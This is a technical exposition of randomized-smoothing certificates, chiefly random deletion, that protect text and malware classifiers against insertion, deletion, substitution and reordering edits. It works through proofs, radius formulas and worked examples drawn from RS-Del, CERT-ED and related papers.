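# Random deletion and shuffling as certified defences against insertion, deletion and reordering attacks

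## How texts and byte files are edited, and how random smoothing gives guarantees

A text classifier sorts text into classes such as spam and legitimate mail, and a malware detector labels program files as malicious or benign. Both are often neural networks, and an attacker can often change their answer by altering a few words or bytes, while the message still reads the same or the program still does its damage. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. Randomized smoothing defends against these attacks by classifying many randomly altered copies of an input, taking a vote, and using the vote to prove that no small edit can change the answer. It became established on images, where an attack changes pixel values but not the number of pixels. Edits to texts and files can also change their length and order, and random deletion and random shuffling are two ways to extend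 the proof to such edits.

### Four kinds of edit

Each row below applies one edit to both the message "claim your free prize today" and a sequence of six bytes from a Windows program. A byte is a number from 0 to 255. The six bytes, an example from *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023), encode three machine instructions: 85 stores a register, 139 236 copies one register into another, and 131 236 92 sets aside 92 bytes of working memory.

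| Edit | Text | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| None | claim your free prize today | 85 139 236 131 236 92 |
| Insertion | claim your totally free prize today | 85 144 139 236 131 236 92 |
| Deletion | claim free prize today | 139 236 131 236 92 |
| Substitution | claim your free gift today | 85 139 236 131 236 96 |
| Move | today claim your free prize | 139 236 131 236 92 85 |

The inserted byte 144 is an instruction that does nothing, so these instructions still do what they did, although every later byte moves one place along. Deleting the 85, or moving it to the end, would probably make the program crash, and a crashed program is no use to an attacker. A guarantee has to cover such files anyway, because nobody can specify exactly which edited files still work. Huang and colleagues point out that the extra coverage does no harm, because it makes the guarantee stronger than it needs to be.

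The unit of editing is the token. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) splits text at white space, so each token is a word. In a program file, a token can be a byte or a whole instruction, and the choice affects the number of edits. For example, removing the two-byte instruction 139 236 counts as two edits if tokens are bytes, but one if they are instructions.

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) shows that published attacks on text classifiers use all four edits. TextFooler finds the words that most affect a prediction and swaps them for synonyms. BAE-Insert adds plausible words proposed by a language model, InputReduction removes the least important words one at a time, and WordReorder shuffles a run of neighbouring words. Reordering alone lowered accuracy across five datasets by an average of 18.3% for an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text word by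 word, and 15.4% for BERT, a widely used pretrained language model.

### Three ways to compare two sequences

A proof about small edits needs a way to measure their size. The Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length hold different tokens. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. The longest common subsequence is the longest series of tokens that appears in both sequences in the same order, though not necessarily in adjacent positions.

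"claim your free prize today" and "today claim your free prize" have different words at every position, so their Hamming distance is 5. Their Levenshtein distance is 2, because deleting "today" from the end of the first text and inserting it at the front produces the second. One edit is not enough, since a single edit that preserves the length must be a substitution, which changes only one position. The longest common subsequence is "claim your free prize", which has four words. In the byte example, moving the 85 to the end gives a Hamming distance of 6, a Levenshtein distance of 2 and a longest common subsequence of five bytes.

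The longest common subsequence also gives a distance, which is the sum of the two sequences' lengths minus twice the length of the subsequence. This is the number of edits an attacker needs when only insertions and deletions are available. For the moved word it is 5 + 5 − 8 = 2, the same as the Levenshtein distance. Replacing "prize" with "gift" also gives 2, because without substitutions the attacker has to delete one word and insert another, while the Levenshtein distance is 1.

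Such counts are called edit distances, and their values depend on which operations the attacker may use. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) note in *AdaptDel* that the distance can be asymmetric if the attacker may insert but not delete, or the reverse, because insertions alone can turn a short text into a longer one but not back again. *Text-CRS* instead measures reordering by position displacement, the total number of places that all the words have moved. Moving "today" gives a total of 8, four places for "today" and one for each of the other four words.

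### Why one inserted word defeats a substitution certificate

A certificate is a proof that a classifier's prediction is the same for every input within a stated distance of the given one. According to a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, several certificates for text that work with any network architecture, including SAFER, RanMASK and CISS, cover only substitutions. In *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) used RanMASK to certify more than half of the items in AG News, a standard collection of short news texts, against any change of five words. On SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the figure was two words.

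Inserting a single word at the front of a news item changes its length, so the Hamming distance between the original and the edited text is undefined. Many classifiers pad every text with blank tokens or cut it to a fixed length, which makes the distance defined but still large, because each original word has shifted by one place and nearly every position now holds a different word. An AG News item has about 38 words on average, so one insertion at the start produces a Hamming distance close to 38, while the certificate only covers distances up to 5. An insertion near the end shifts fewer words, but the attacker chooses where to insert.

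In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues use a real spam message to illustrate the gap between edit-distance and substitution certificates. An attack program called Clare added two words to the message, a Levenshtein distance of 2. Their edit-distance certificate for that message holds up to a distance of 3, so it covers the attack. A substitution certificate does not, although the classifier behind it may well still label the altered message correctly.

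### Random copies and a vote

Defences without proofs have a poor record. Huang and colleagues recount in *RS-Del* that new attacks had broken six of nine such defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference, months before the event, and that attackers defeated another thirteen soon afterwards. A certificate rules out any successful attack within its stated distance, even by an attacker who has unlimited computing power and knows the model, the source of randomness and the certification procedure.

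Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, set out the procedure that later work on text and files follows. It starts from an ordinary trained model, the base classifier. A random process turns the input x into an altered copy z; for images Cohen and colleagues add random noise to the pixels, and for text one might drop words. The score of a class y is the probability that the base classifier f_b returns y on such a copy:

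p_y(x) = Pr[f_b(z) = y].

The smoothed classifier returns the class with the highest score, and μ is that score. If the base classifier labels 93% of the possible copies of a message as spam, weighted by probability, the smoothed classifier returns "spam" and μ is 0.93. The procedure only queries the base classifier, so it works for networks of any size and design.

A certificate follows because the base classifier gives the same answer to the same copy, whichever input that copy came from. If two inputs produce nearly the same distribution of copies, the votes on them can differ only a little, and a large enough majority on one must still be a majority on the other. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, give a short proof of this for substitutions. Their random copies keep k of the d tokens (pixels, in their experiments),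 chosen at random, and blank out the rest. Suppose an attacker changes ρ tokens. Whenever the kept positions include none of the changed ones, the copy of the original and the copy of the altered input are identical, so the base classifier's answers agree. The probability that the kept positions include at least one changed token is

Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Disagreement is possible only in those cases, so no class's score can move by more than Δ. If μ − Δ is above one half, the winning class keeps more than half the votes after any change of ρ tokens, and no other class can overtake it.

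Suppose a text has 100 words and each copy keeps 10. If two words are changed, Δ is about 0.19, so a score above 0.69 is enough for a certificate. If six are changed, Δ is about 0.48 and the score must exceed 0.98. If seven are changed, Δ exceeds 0.5, so no score is high enough. Inserting a single word at the front shifts all the others, so all 100 positions may change, Δ equals 1, and the bound gives no guarantee.

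Keeping fewer tokens lowers Δ but gives the base classifier less information. On MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi measured about 32% accuracy when copies kept 5 pixels and about 97% when they kept 45. With 45 pixels kept, they certified more than half of the test images against any change of up to 8 pixels. A conventionally trained network generally does poorly on the random copies, so practitioners train the base classifier on copies altered in the same way.

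For edit distance, the random copies must also vary in length, since texts a few edits apart can have different lengths. Random deletion varies the length, and it can produce the same copy, "claim free today", from both the original message and the version with "totally" in it. Huang and colleagues note in *RS-Del* that a defence against insertions does not have to insert tokens at random, because the proof needs only that inputs close in edit distance yield statistically close distributions of copies. Text-CRS instead shuffles word order and adds noise to the embeddings, the vectors of numbers that a language model uses to represent words.

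### Estimating the score from a sample

Exact scores are infeasible to compute for all but short inputs. Each word of a 100-word text can be kept or deleted, which gives 2^100 deletion patterns, about 10^30, and the base classifier would have to process the result of each. The standard remedy is Monte Carlo estimation, which draws a random sample of the edited copies and uses it to bound the score statistically.

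Cohen and colleagues do this with two separate batches. They use the first only to pick the class with the most votes. The second, drawn afresh and usually larger, gives a lower confidence bound on that class's score, which is a value the true score exceeds with a chosen probability. Using one batch for both steps would bias the result, because a class that came first partly by luck would also have an inflated count. If the lower bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains and issues neither a prediction nor a certificate. Otherwise, the bound replaces μ in the distance formula.

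In their experiments on files and text, *RS-Del* and *CERT-ED* used 1,000 copies to choose the class, 4,000 to bound its score, and an error level of 5%. If the classifier assigns the chosen class to 3,600 of the 4,000 copies, the lower bound is about 0.89, slightly under the observed 0.90. If it does so for 2,030 copies, the observed share is just over one half but the bound is about 0.49, so the procedure abstains. Even when all n copies receive the chosen class, the best available lower bound at error level α is α^(1/n), or about 0.9993 for these settings, which limits the distance that can be certified for any input. For images, Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to choose the class, 100,000 to bound its score, and a stricter error level of 0.1%, which took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

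The procedure rarely abstained in the malware experiments of *RS-Del*. On Sleipnir2, one of the two collections of Windows programs tested, it abstained on at most 0.2% of test files at byte deletion rates from 90% to 99.5%, and on 3.4% at 99.9%.

The 5% is the chance, for a given input, that an unlucky draw of copies leads the procedure to issue an invalid certificate. If the certificate is valid, an attack against it has zero chance of succeeding. But the certificate describes the smoothed classifier with its exact scores, while a system in use answers each message with a sampled vote. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker who stays just inside the certified distance can bring the true score so close to one half that the sampled vote often abstains.

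### Certified radius and certified accuracy

The certified radius of an input is the largest distance from it within which the method can guarantee that the prediction stays the same. A radius of 3 guarantees that three or fewer edits can't change the prediction, but the radius is conservative, so four edits might not change it either.

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and certifies to a radius of at least r. Suppose a test set has five messages. The classifier labels three of them correctly, with radii of 0, 2 and 6, mislabels one with a radius of 5, and abstains on the last. Certified accuracy is then 60% at radius 0, 40% at radius 2 and 20% at radius 3. The mislabelled message never counts, even though its certificate is valid, because a certificate guarantees only that the label is stable, not that it is correct.

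Stability can be a mistake in some tasks. Huang and colleagues give the example of "He likes cat", which is one substitution away from "He hates cat". A sentiment classifier with a certified radius of 1 at the first sentence must give both sentences the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. A large radius makes more sense for detecting malicious files or fake news in long articles, because a single byte or word seldom determines the correct label.

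Checking every neighbour would also prove stability in principle, but there are far too many to check. At a radius of 128 byte edits, replacing each byte at 128 fixed positions with one of its 255 alternatives gives 255^128 different files, more than 10^308, and each would require a query to the classifier. Counting all choices of positions as well as insertions and deletions, there are more than 10^606 files within that radius of a 10-kilobyte file. The sampling procedure with the settings above makes 5,000 queries.

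## Proof that random deletion protects against insertions, deletions and substitutions

In *RS-Del*, Huang and colleagues make the random copies only by deleting tokens. They delete each one independently with a fixed probability, the deletion rate p_del, and join the remaining tokens in their original order.

A deletion pattern is a choice of which tokens to keep. In a text of n tokens, a pattern that keeps k of them has probability

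p_del^(n − k) · (1 − p_del)^k.

At a deletion rate of 90%, copies of a 100-word text have 10 words on average. Different deletion patterns can produce the same copy. For example, keeping only the first or only the third word of "free gift free prize" gives "free".

The copies have no gaps where tokens were deleted, so an inserted word leaves no trace once deletion removes it. Masking, the method of Levine and Feizi, instead leaves a blank for every hidden token, so an inserted word changes the copy even when the mask covers it.

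### When the deletions remove every edit

Suppose an attacker changes "claim your free prize today" into "claim your totally free gift today", using one insertion and one substitution. We then randomly delete words from a copy of each text, using the same coin tosses for both. Each of the four shared words gets one toss, which applies in both copies. "Prize" and "gift" also share a toss, and "totally" gets its own. If these last two tosses both come up "delete", the copies contain only shared words and are identical. This happens with probability p_del^2, or 81% at a deletion rate of 90%.

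With r edits there are r such tosses, so the copies are identical with probability at least p_del^r. The base classifier gives identical copies the same answer, and the answers can differ only in the other cases, which have a probability of at most 1 − p_del^r. The winning class, whose score on the original text is μ, therefore has a score of at least

μ − 1 + p_del^r

on the edited text. Using common tosses does not affect either score, because the tosses within each text are still independent of one another.

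This is Levine and Feizi's argument for masking, applied to random deletion, and it is a complete proof for the Levenshtein distance. Huang and colleagues derive the same formula through the longest common subsequence. Their proof is longer, but it also gives a separate bound for each mix of insertions, deletions and substitutions, which is stronger against some attackers, such as one who can only delete.

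### Pairing the deletion patterns of two texts

A three-word text is short enough to list every copy that random deletion can produce. In this example, a substitution changes "claim free prize" to "claim free gift". At a deletion rate of 0.5, each of the eight deletion patterns has probability 1/8.

| Words kept | Copy of the original | Copy of the edited text | Identical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (empty) | (empty) | yes |
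| first | claim | claim | yes |
| second | free | free | yes |
| first, second | claim free | claim free | yes |
| third | prize | gift | no |
| first, third | claim prize | claim gift | no |
| second, third | free prize | free gift | no |
| all | claim free prize | claim free gift | no |

Suppose the base classifier labels every copy of the original as spam except the empty one, so μ is 7/8. The edited text also produces three of the seven copies labelled as spam, so its spam score is at least 3/8. The formula gives the same bound, 7/8 − 1 + 1/2 = 3/8. The score is exactly 3/8 if the classifier labels every copy containing "gift" as legitimate.

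The general proof applies the same counting to texts of any length. Let x be the original text with n tokens, x′ the edited text with n′ tokens, and L the length of their longest common subsequence. In the example, that subsequence is "claim free", so L is 2.

Choose one occurrence of the longest common subsequence, of length L, in x and one in x′, and consider only the patterns that delete every token outside it. There are 2^L such patterns for each text. Each pattern for x has exactly one partner for x′, which keeps the same tokens of the subsequence. For example, keeping only the first and third tokens gives the same copy from either text. Because partners always produce identical copies, the base classifier gives the same answer on both.

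The pattern for x′ is p_del^(n′ − n) times as probable as its partner, whatever k is, because both keep k tokens but the pattern for x′ deletes n′ − k tokens and its partner deletes n − k. If the attacker inserts "your" to make "claim your free prize", the new text has 16 patterns with probability 1/16 each, so every pattern of the original has a partner half as probable. If the attacker instead deletes "prize", the new text has four patterns with probability 1/4 each, and each is twice as probable as its partner.

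A pattern for x has no partner if it keeps at least one of the n − L tokens outside the common subsequence. Such patterns have a total probability of 1 − p_del^(n − L). Even if the base classifier returns the winning class for all of them, the paired patterns must contribute at least μ − 1 + p_del^(n − L) to the score.

**Carrying those votes over to the edited text.** Multiplying by the factor p_del^(n′ − n) gives the part of the score on x′ that comes from paired patterns. The unpaired patterns of x′ may add more votes for the winning class, but the proof counts them as zero. The result is Theorem 5 of *RS-Del*:

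p_y(x′) ≥ p_del^(n′ − n) · (μ − 1 + p_del^(n − L)).

When the attacker deletes "prize", the theorem gives 2 × (7/8 − 1/2) = 3/4. This is the exact score, because the classifier labels three of the four copies of "claim free" as spam. When the attacker inserts "your", the bound is 1/2 × 7/8 = 7/16.

### The worst edit within a given distance

Theorem 5 compares two particular texts, but a certificate has to hold for every text within r edits. To find the worst of them, it helps to write the bound in terms of what the attacker does. Suppose the attacker substitutes s tokens, deletes d and inserts i. The length then changes by i − d. The original tokens that the attacker leaves alone form a common subsequence, so at most s + d tokens of x lie outside the longest one. The bound becomes

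p_del^(i − d) · (μ − 1 + p_del^(s + d)).

Huang and colleagues count the edits that turn the edited text back into the original, so an attacker's insertion counts as a deletion and vice versa. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) defines the counts in the forward direction, from the original to the edited text, but keeps the exponents for the backward direction. Its bounds for pure insertion and pure deletion are therefore swapped. Its bound for all three operations together is correct, because the worst case involves only substitutions.

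To see why, fix the total number of edits at r, so that s = r − i − d. The bound can then be rearranged as

p_del^(−d) · (p_del^r − (1 − μ) · p_del^i).

Each extra insertion reduces the amount subtracted inside the bracket, and each extra deletion multiplies the whole expression by 1/p_del, which is greater than one. Both raise the bound when the bracket is positive, as it is at every distance the method can certify. The bound is therefore smallest with r substitutions and no insertions or deletions, where it equals μ − 1 + p_del^r, the Levenshtein certificate of Theorem 7.

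The lower bound can vary widely with the type of attack. With a deletion rate of 90% and a score of 0.99, it is 0.521 after six substitutions, 0.526 after six insertions, 0.719 after three insertions and three deletions, and 0.981 after six deletions. Deletions lower the bound so little because every copy that survives them becomes more probable.

Since substitutions are the worst case, a certificate for all three operations has the same radius as one for substitutions alone. Huang and colleagues prove that when the deletion rate equals the share of masked tokens and both methods have the same score, the bound for deletion is at least as high as the bound for masking. For a 100-word text with six substitutions, masking that keeps exactly 10 words needs a score above 0.978, while random deletion at 90% needs about 0.969. In practice the scores may differ, because one base classifier takes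 texts full of blanks as input and the other takes short runs of surviving words.

### The certified radius and its ceiling

The prediction cannot change as long as μ − 1 + p_del^r is at least some threshold ν. In the plain case ν is 1/2, a simple majority. A developer who considers one kind of error worse than another can choose other thresholds, which a later section covers. Rearranging gives

p_del^r ≥ 1 + ν − μ.

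Taking logarithms and dividing by log p_del, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the certified radius:

r* = floor(log(1 + ν − μ) / log p_del),

where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. For a deletion rate of 90% and a score of 0.99, this is log 0.51 / log 0.9 = 6.39, so the radius is 6. After six edits the score is still at least 0.521, but after seven the bound is only 0.468. Using the lower confidence bound in place of μ can only shorten the radius, so the certificate remains valid whenever that bound is.

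Even if the classifier gives every copy the winning class, the radius is limited. With μ = 1 and ν = 1/2, the condition is p_del^r ≥ 1/2, so the maximum radius is the largest r for which random deletion removes all r edited tokens from at least half of the copies.

| Deletion rate | Average tokens kept per 1,000 | Radius at μ = 0.7 | Radius at μ = 0.9 | Ceiling (μ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
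| 95% | 50 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| 99% | 10 | 22 | 50 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 5 | 44 | 101 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 223 | 510 | 692 |

The ceiling on certified edits is close to 0.69 divided by the share of tokens kept, so halving that share roughly doubles the ceiling. At a deletion rate of 50%, the ceiling is a single edit, which would leave the bound at exactly one half. A lower confidence bound from a finite sample is always below 1, so a 50% deletion rate cannot certify any edit in practice. This is why experiments use much higher rates.

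The formula does not depend on the length of the text. At a deletion rate of 90%, the ceiling is six edits whether the text has 100 words or 10,000. About 1,000 words of the longer text would remain after deletion, so the base classifier could probably tolerate a higher rate on it.

At each deletion rate in the table, the smoothed classifier returns the same class for all texts no longer than the ceiling, which is a limitation for very short texts. At a 90% rate, for example, 59% of the copies of a five-word message are empty. The base classifier gives every empty copy the same answer, so all five-word messages get the same class. The same is true of every text of up to six words, because 0.9^6 is still above one half. This must hold if the certificates are valid, since six edits can turn any text of up to six words into any other.

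On long inputs, the ceiling can be the main constraint. In the malware experiments of *RS-Del*, the median certified radii on Sleipnir2 at the five rates in the table were 6, 13, 68, 137 and 688 bytes. Sampling limits the usable score to about 0.9993, which lowers the ceilings at the last two rates to 137 and 691 bytes. The median file therefore reached the practical ceiling at the first four rates and came close at the fifth. A base classifier with better votes would hardly increase these medians, so raising them further would take a higher deletion rate or a stronger proof.

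### Why the proof avoids the usual tool

The standard way to get the strongest possible bound is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of statistical tests. It identifies the worst base classifier that still has the known score μ on the original text. The lemma ranks the possible copies by the ratio of their probability under the edited text to their probability under the original. The worst classifier assigns the winning class to the copies with the lowest ratios first, until their total probability under the original reaches μ. Its score on the edited text is the minimum for any base classifier with score μ on the original, so the bound is tight, meaning that it can't be improved without more information about the classifier.

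In the three-word example, the four copies containing "prize" have a ratio of 0 because the edited text never produces them. The worst classifier therefore labels them all as spam, which gives the original text a score of 1/2. To reach 7/8, it must also label as spam three of the four copies that both texts can produce, and these give the edited text a score of 3/8.

For images with added Gaussian noise, Cohen and colleagues could solve the problem once for each distance, because all changes of the same size give the same worst case. Edits to a sequence lack this symmetry. The probability of a copy depends on how many deletion patterns produce it, which depends on which tokens recur and in what order. If an attacker replaces one "free" in "free gift free prize", the copy "free" becomes half as probable, while the empty copy stays as probable as before. The same approach would therefore require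 computing the ratios for exponentially many copies, and repeating this for every text within the radius. Huang and colleagues write that the approach "seems insurmountable" in their setting, and accept a bound that is easier to prove but may be too low.

### Where the bound is too low

The proof lowers its bound on the winning class's probability by making two worst-case assumptions. It assumes that the base classifier picks the winning class for every unpaired pattern of the original text and for no unpaired pattern of the edited text. The two assumptions can't always both hold, because an unpaired pattern of the original text and one of the edited text can produce the same copy, and the base classifier must then give both the same answer.

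Theorem 5's bound can be loose when a word moves. If "today" moves from the end of "claim your free prize today" to the front, the longest common subsequence is "claim your free prize". Both texts can produce the one-word copy "today", but the pairing leaves it out because "today" is outside that subsequence. The copies of the two texts can differ only if they keep "today" and at least one other word. At a deletion rate of 90%, the probability of this is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9^4), so the score can fall by at most about 0.034. Theorem 5 gives a bound of 0.1. The radius formula gives 0.19, because the Levenshtein distance is 2 and the formula treats every change at that distance as two substitutions.

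Against substitutions with new words, by contrast, no proof that treats the base classifier as a black box can certify more edits than the ceiling. Imagine a base classifier that returns the winning class unless the copy contains a word that was not in the original text. Its score on the original is 1. If an attacker replaces r words with new ones, its score falls to exactly p_del^r, the probability that all the new words are deleted. This argument requires the vocabulary to contain at least one word that the text does not use. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues assume a vocabulary of 50,265 words, so for ordinary texts such a word always exists.

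The same reasoning applies to scores below 1 when no word in the text occurs twice. The worst classifier then misses only copies that both texts produce, as in the three-word example, and the bound μ − 1 + p_del^r is exact apart from rounding. When tokens repeat, the bound can be looser than necessary. For example, a long executable file may contain all 256 byte values many times. An attacker then has no unused byte to insert, so the example of the classifier that reacts to new tokens no longer applies. A tighter certificate may be possible for such files, but nobody has shown how to compute one.

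Even an exact bound would understate the robustness of most real systems. The certificate uses only the score and the deletion rate, so it has to hold for the worst base classifier with that score. A trained spam filter is unlikely to change its answer every time a single new word survives deletion.

### Tight certificates for sets and for masking

The difficulty with the Neyman-Pearson lemma comes from the order of the tokens. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) proves a tight certificate for point clouds, which are unordered sets of points on the surface of an object. The attacker may change, add or delete points, so the number of points can vary, as the length of a text can.

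Because point clouds have no order, the distance between two of them can be calculated without searching over sequences of edits. It is the number of points in the larger cloud minus the number that the two clouds share. Each random copy contains exactly k points, and every choice of k points is equally probable. The possible copies therefore fall into three groups: those that only the original cloud can produce, those that only the altered cloud can produce, and those that both can. For every copy in the last group, the ratio of its probabilities under the two clouds is the same. Liu and colleagues can then apply the lemma by counting combinations. They also prove that the certificate is tight, which means that for any larger distance there is a classifier with the same scores whose prediction changes or ends in a tie on some altered cloud within that distance.

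When the attacker only changes points and there are two classes, Liu and colleagues' condition is the one that Levine and Feizi derived for masking. If each copy keeps 16 of 2,048 points, the ceiling is 86 changed points. Random deletion that keeps an average of 16 tokens from a sequence of the same length has a ceiling of 88, so the simpler proof for sequences is no weaker at the ceiling. The advantage of the method for sets is that its certificate is known to be the best possible at every score and for every mix of changes. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on ModelNet40, a collection of 3D models of everyday objects, the method certified 69.7% of the test objects against any change of 30 points.

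*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) derives tight bounds for text under random masking and random replacement of tokens. It treats the search for the worst base classifier as a knapsack problem, in which items are chosen by weight and value. Each possible copy is an item, with its probability under the original text as its weight and its probability under the altered text as its value. The worst classifier is the selection with total weight μ and the lowest total value. If the base classifier can only answer yes or no, the items cannot be split, which can raise the bound slightly. Grouping copies with the same ratio of value to weight keeps the calculation manageable. With random replacement, the paper certifies a detector of harmful prompts built on GPT-4o to an average radius of 2.02 substituted tokens. Both random processes preserve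 the length of the text, so the certificates cover substitutions but not insertions or deletions.

In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues also use a knapsack calculation, but for deletion rates that vary between texts. They apply it only to the paired patterns and again count votes from the edited text's unpaired patterns as zero. They describe the resulting bound as "valid, though not necessarily tight". At a fixed deletion rate, it is approximately equal to the earlier bound. In November 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues still used μ − 1 + p_del^r as the edit-distance certificate in their experiments on text.

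## Guarantees for one kind of edit, several classes and unequal error costs

Some attacks use only one of the three kinds of edit that the Levenshtein certificate covers. BAE-Insert only adds words, and InputReduction only removes them. The previous section's bound for a pair of texts also gives a radius for each of these cases, and the radius for removal can be several times the Levenshtein radius.

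### Adding tokens and removing tokens

Let x be the input on which the defender measured the score μ. Suppose a neighbour contains all of x with r tokens added. Random deletion removes all the added tokens with probability p_del^r, and the copies in which this happens have the same distribution as copies of x. A share μ of them therefore gets the winning class. The score on x gives no information about copies that keep an added token, so the proof assumes that they all go to other classes. The neighbour's score is at least

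p_del^r · μ.

Now suppose the neighbour is x with r tokens removed. Its copies have the same distribution as those copies of x from which all r tokens happen to be missing, a group that makes up p_del^r of the total. Only 1 − μ of all the copies of x go to other classes. Even if all of those are in this group, they make up no more than (1 − μ)/p_del^r of it. The neighbour's score is at least

1 − (1 − μ)/p_del^r.

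Requiring each bound to be at least the threshold ν gives the two radii:

- tokens added: floor(log(ν/μ) / log p_del)
- tokens removed: floor(log((1 − μ)/(1 − ν)) / log p_del)

With a deletion rate of 90%, a score of 0.99 and a threshold of 1/2, the radius is 6 for added tokens and 37 for removed tokens. At 37 removals, the relevant group is about 2.03% of the copies of x. Copies with the wrong class make up 1% of the total, so they cannot form a majority of the group. At 38 removals, the group shrinks to 1.82%, so they could form a majority.

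The table gives the radii at a 90% deletion rate for other scores.

| Score μ | Tokens added | Tokens removed | Any mix, with substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 6 | 37 | 6 |
| 0.999 | 6 | 58 | 6 |

Removal is easy to certify because a shortened text produces no copy that x could not also produce. An attacker who removes tokens can only increase the existing wrong copies' share of the vote. An added token creates copies that the defender has never sampled, and the base classifier might get every one of them wrong. The radius for added tokens therefore has the same ceiling as the Levenshtein radius, however good the score is.

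The radius for removed tokens has no such ceiling. If the base classifier assigns the winning class to every copy of x, no removal can change the prediction. In practice, the number of sampled copies limits the radius. If all 4,000 copies get the winning class, the lower confidence bound certifies 61 removals at a 90% deletion rate. With 40,000 such copies, it would certify 83. The same increase in sampling would leave the radius for added tokens at 6.

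Because substitutions are the worst case, the Levenshtein radius applies to any attacker who can make them. For an attacker who can add and remove tokens but not substitute them, the radius is the smaller of the two one-sided radii, which with a simple majority is always the one for added tokens.

A single radius can hide much of the protection against removal. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, avoid this for strings of zeros and ones, such as a list of which pairs of people in a social network are linked. They give the attacker one budget for adding links and another for deleting them. The bound for random deletion allows the same treatment. After at most a additions and b removals, the score is at least

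p_del^a · (1 − (1 − μ)/p_del^b).

At a deletion rate of 90% and a score of 0.99, the guarantee covers any combination of up to 5 added and 25 removed tokens. A substitution counts as one addition and one removal, so the same guarantee covers 5 substitutions plus 20 further removals. The Levenshtein certificate for this input covers at most 6 edits in total.

### Which text is the original?

The meaning of "insertion" and "deletion" in these certificates depends on which text the edits start from. *RS-Del* and *CERT-ED* count edits from the neighbour to x, so the insertion row in their tables of radii covers neighbours shorter than x, and gives 37 in the example above. *AdaptDel* counts edits from x to the neighbour, so an insertion makes the neighbour longer.

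The convention suits the setup in *CERT-ED*, where x is the text the classifier receives, possibly after an attack, and its neighbours are the texts the attacker may have started from. Suppose a received message x scores 0.99 for "legitimate" and the attacker can only insert words. The original message is then x with some words removed. If the attacker inserted at most 37 words, the smoothed classifier would have labelled the original as legitimate too.

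Robustness tests usually start from clean inputs instead, so x is the original and its neighbours are the attacked versions. If the attacker inserts words, the neighbours are longer than x, and the radius is 6, as listed in the row labelled "deletion".

| The attacker can only | x is the clean text | x is the received text |
|---|---|---|
| insert | 6 (deletion row) | 37 (insertion row) |
| delete | 37 (insertion row) | 6 (deletion row) |

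*RS-Del* counts edits in both directions. Its general definitions count the edits that turn another input into x, but its description of malware attacks counts the edits that the attacker makes to an original file x. Anyone who used the insertion row for that attacker would claim a radius of 37, but the proof supports only 6.

The two figures are consistent because the radius of 37 applies only if the received message itself scores 0.99. Seven inserted words might push a clean message with that score below one half. The edited message would then have either a different label or a weak majority, which would give it only a small certificate of its own.

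Levenshtein and Hamming distances are symmetric, so the direction makes no difference to certificates that use them. The main robustness measurements in *RS-Del* and *CERT-ED* use these distances, so they need no correction.

### Using the runner-up's score

With more than two classes, requiring a simple majority is stricter than necessary. If a news classifier gives "sport" 48% of the votes and "business" and "politics" 26% each, "sport" wins by a wide margin but cannot be certified under a majority rule. Bojchevski and colleagues note that the threshold of one half is tight for two classes but only sufficient for more than two.

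In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues use a second number, μ′, which is an upper bound on the score of the runner-up. Their proof needs a limit on how far a rival's score can rise. If the attacker inserts i tokens, deletes d and substitutes s, a rival whose score on x is at most μ′ ends with at most

p_del^(i − d) · μ′ + 1 − p_del^(s + i).

The first term comes from the paired deletion patterns of the previous section. The rest comes from assuming that the classifier assigns every unpaired pattern of the edited text to the rival class.

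The resulting Levenshtein certificate also follows from the argument with common coin tosses. After r edits, the copies of the two texts differ with probability at most 1 − p_del^r. Each differing copy can at worst take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two votes. The lead, initially at least μ − μ′, therefore falls by at most 2(1 − p_del^r). It cannot become negative as long as p_del^r is at least (2 + μ′ − μ)/2, so the certified radius is

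floor(log_{p_del}((2 + μ′ − μ)/2)),

where the logarithm has base p_del. With two classes, the runner-up has all the remaining votes and μ′ is 1 − μ. The expression inside the logarithm becomes 3/2 − μ, which is the same as 1 + ν − μ with ν equal to 1/2, so the formula agrees with the earlier one.

How much the second number helps depends on how the losing votes divide. The table uses a deletion rate of 95% and a winning score of 0.6. In one column a single rival class has the remaining 0.4, and in the other two rival classes have 0.2 each.

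| Neighbours of x | Majority rule | Runner-up rule, one rival at 0.4 | Runner-up rule, two rivals at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any mix of edits | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Tokens added | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Tokens removed | 4 | 4 | 9 |

For the classifier that gives "sport" 48%, the runner-up rule certifies two edits of any kind at the same deletion rate.

Such even splits may be uncommon. Cohen and colleagues found that, for images, the votes not given to the top class typically went to one runner-up rather than spreading evenly over the other classes, so they used the majority rule.

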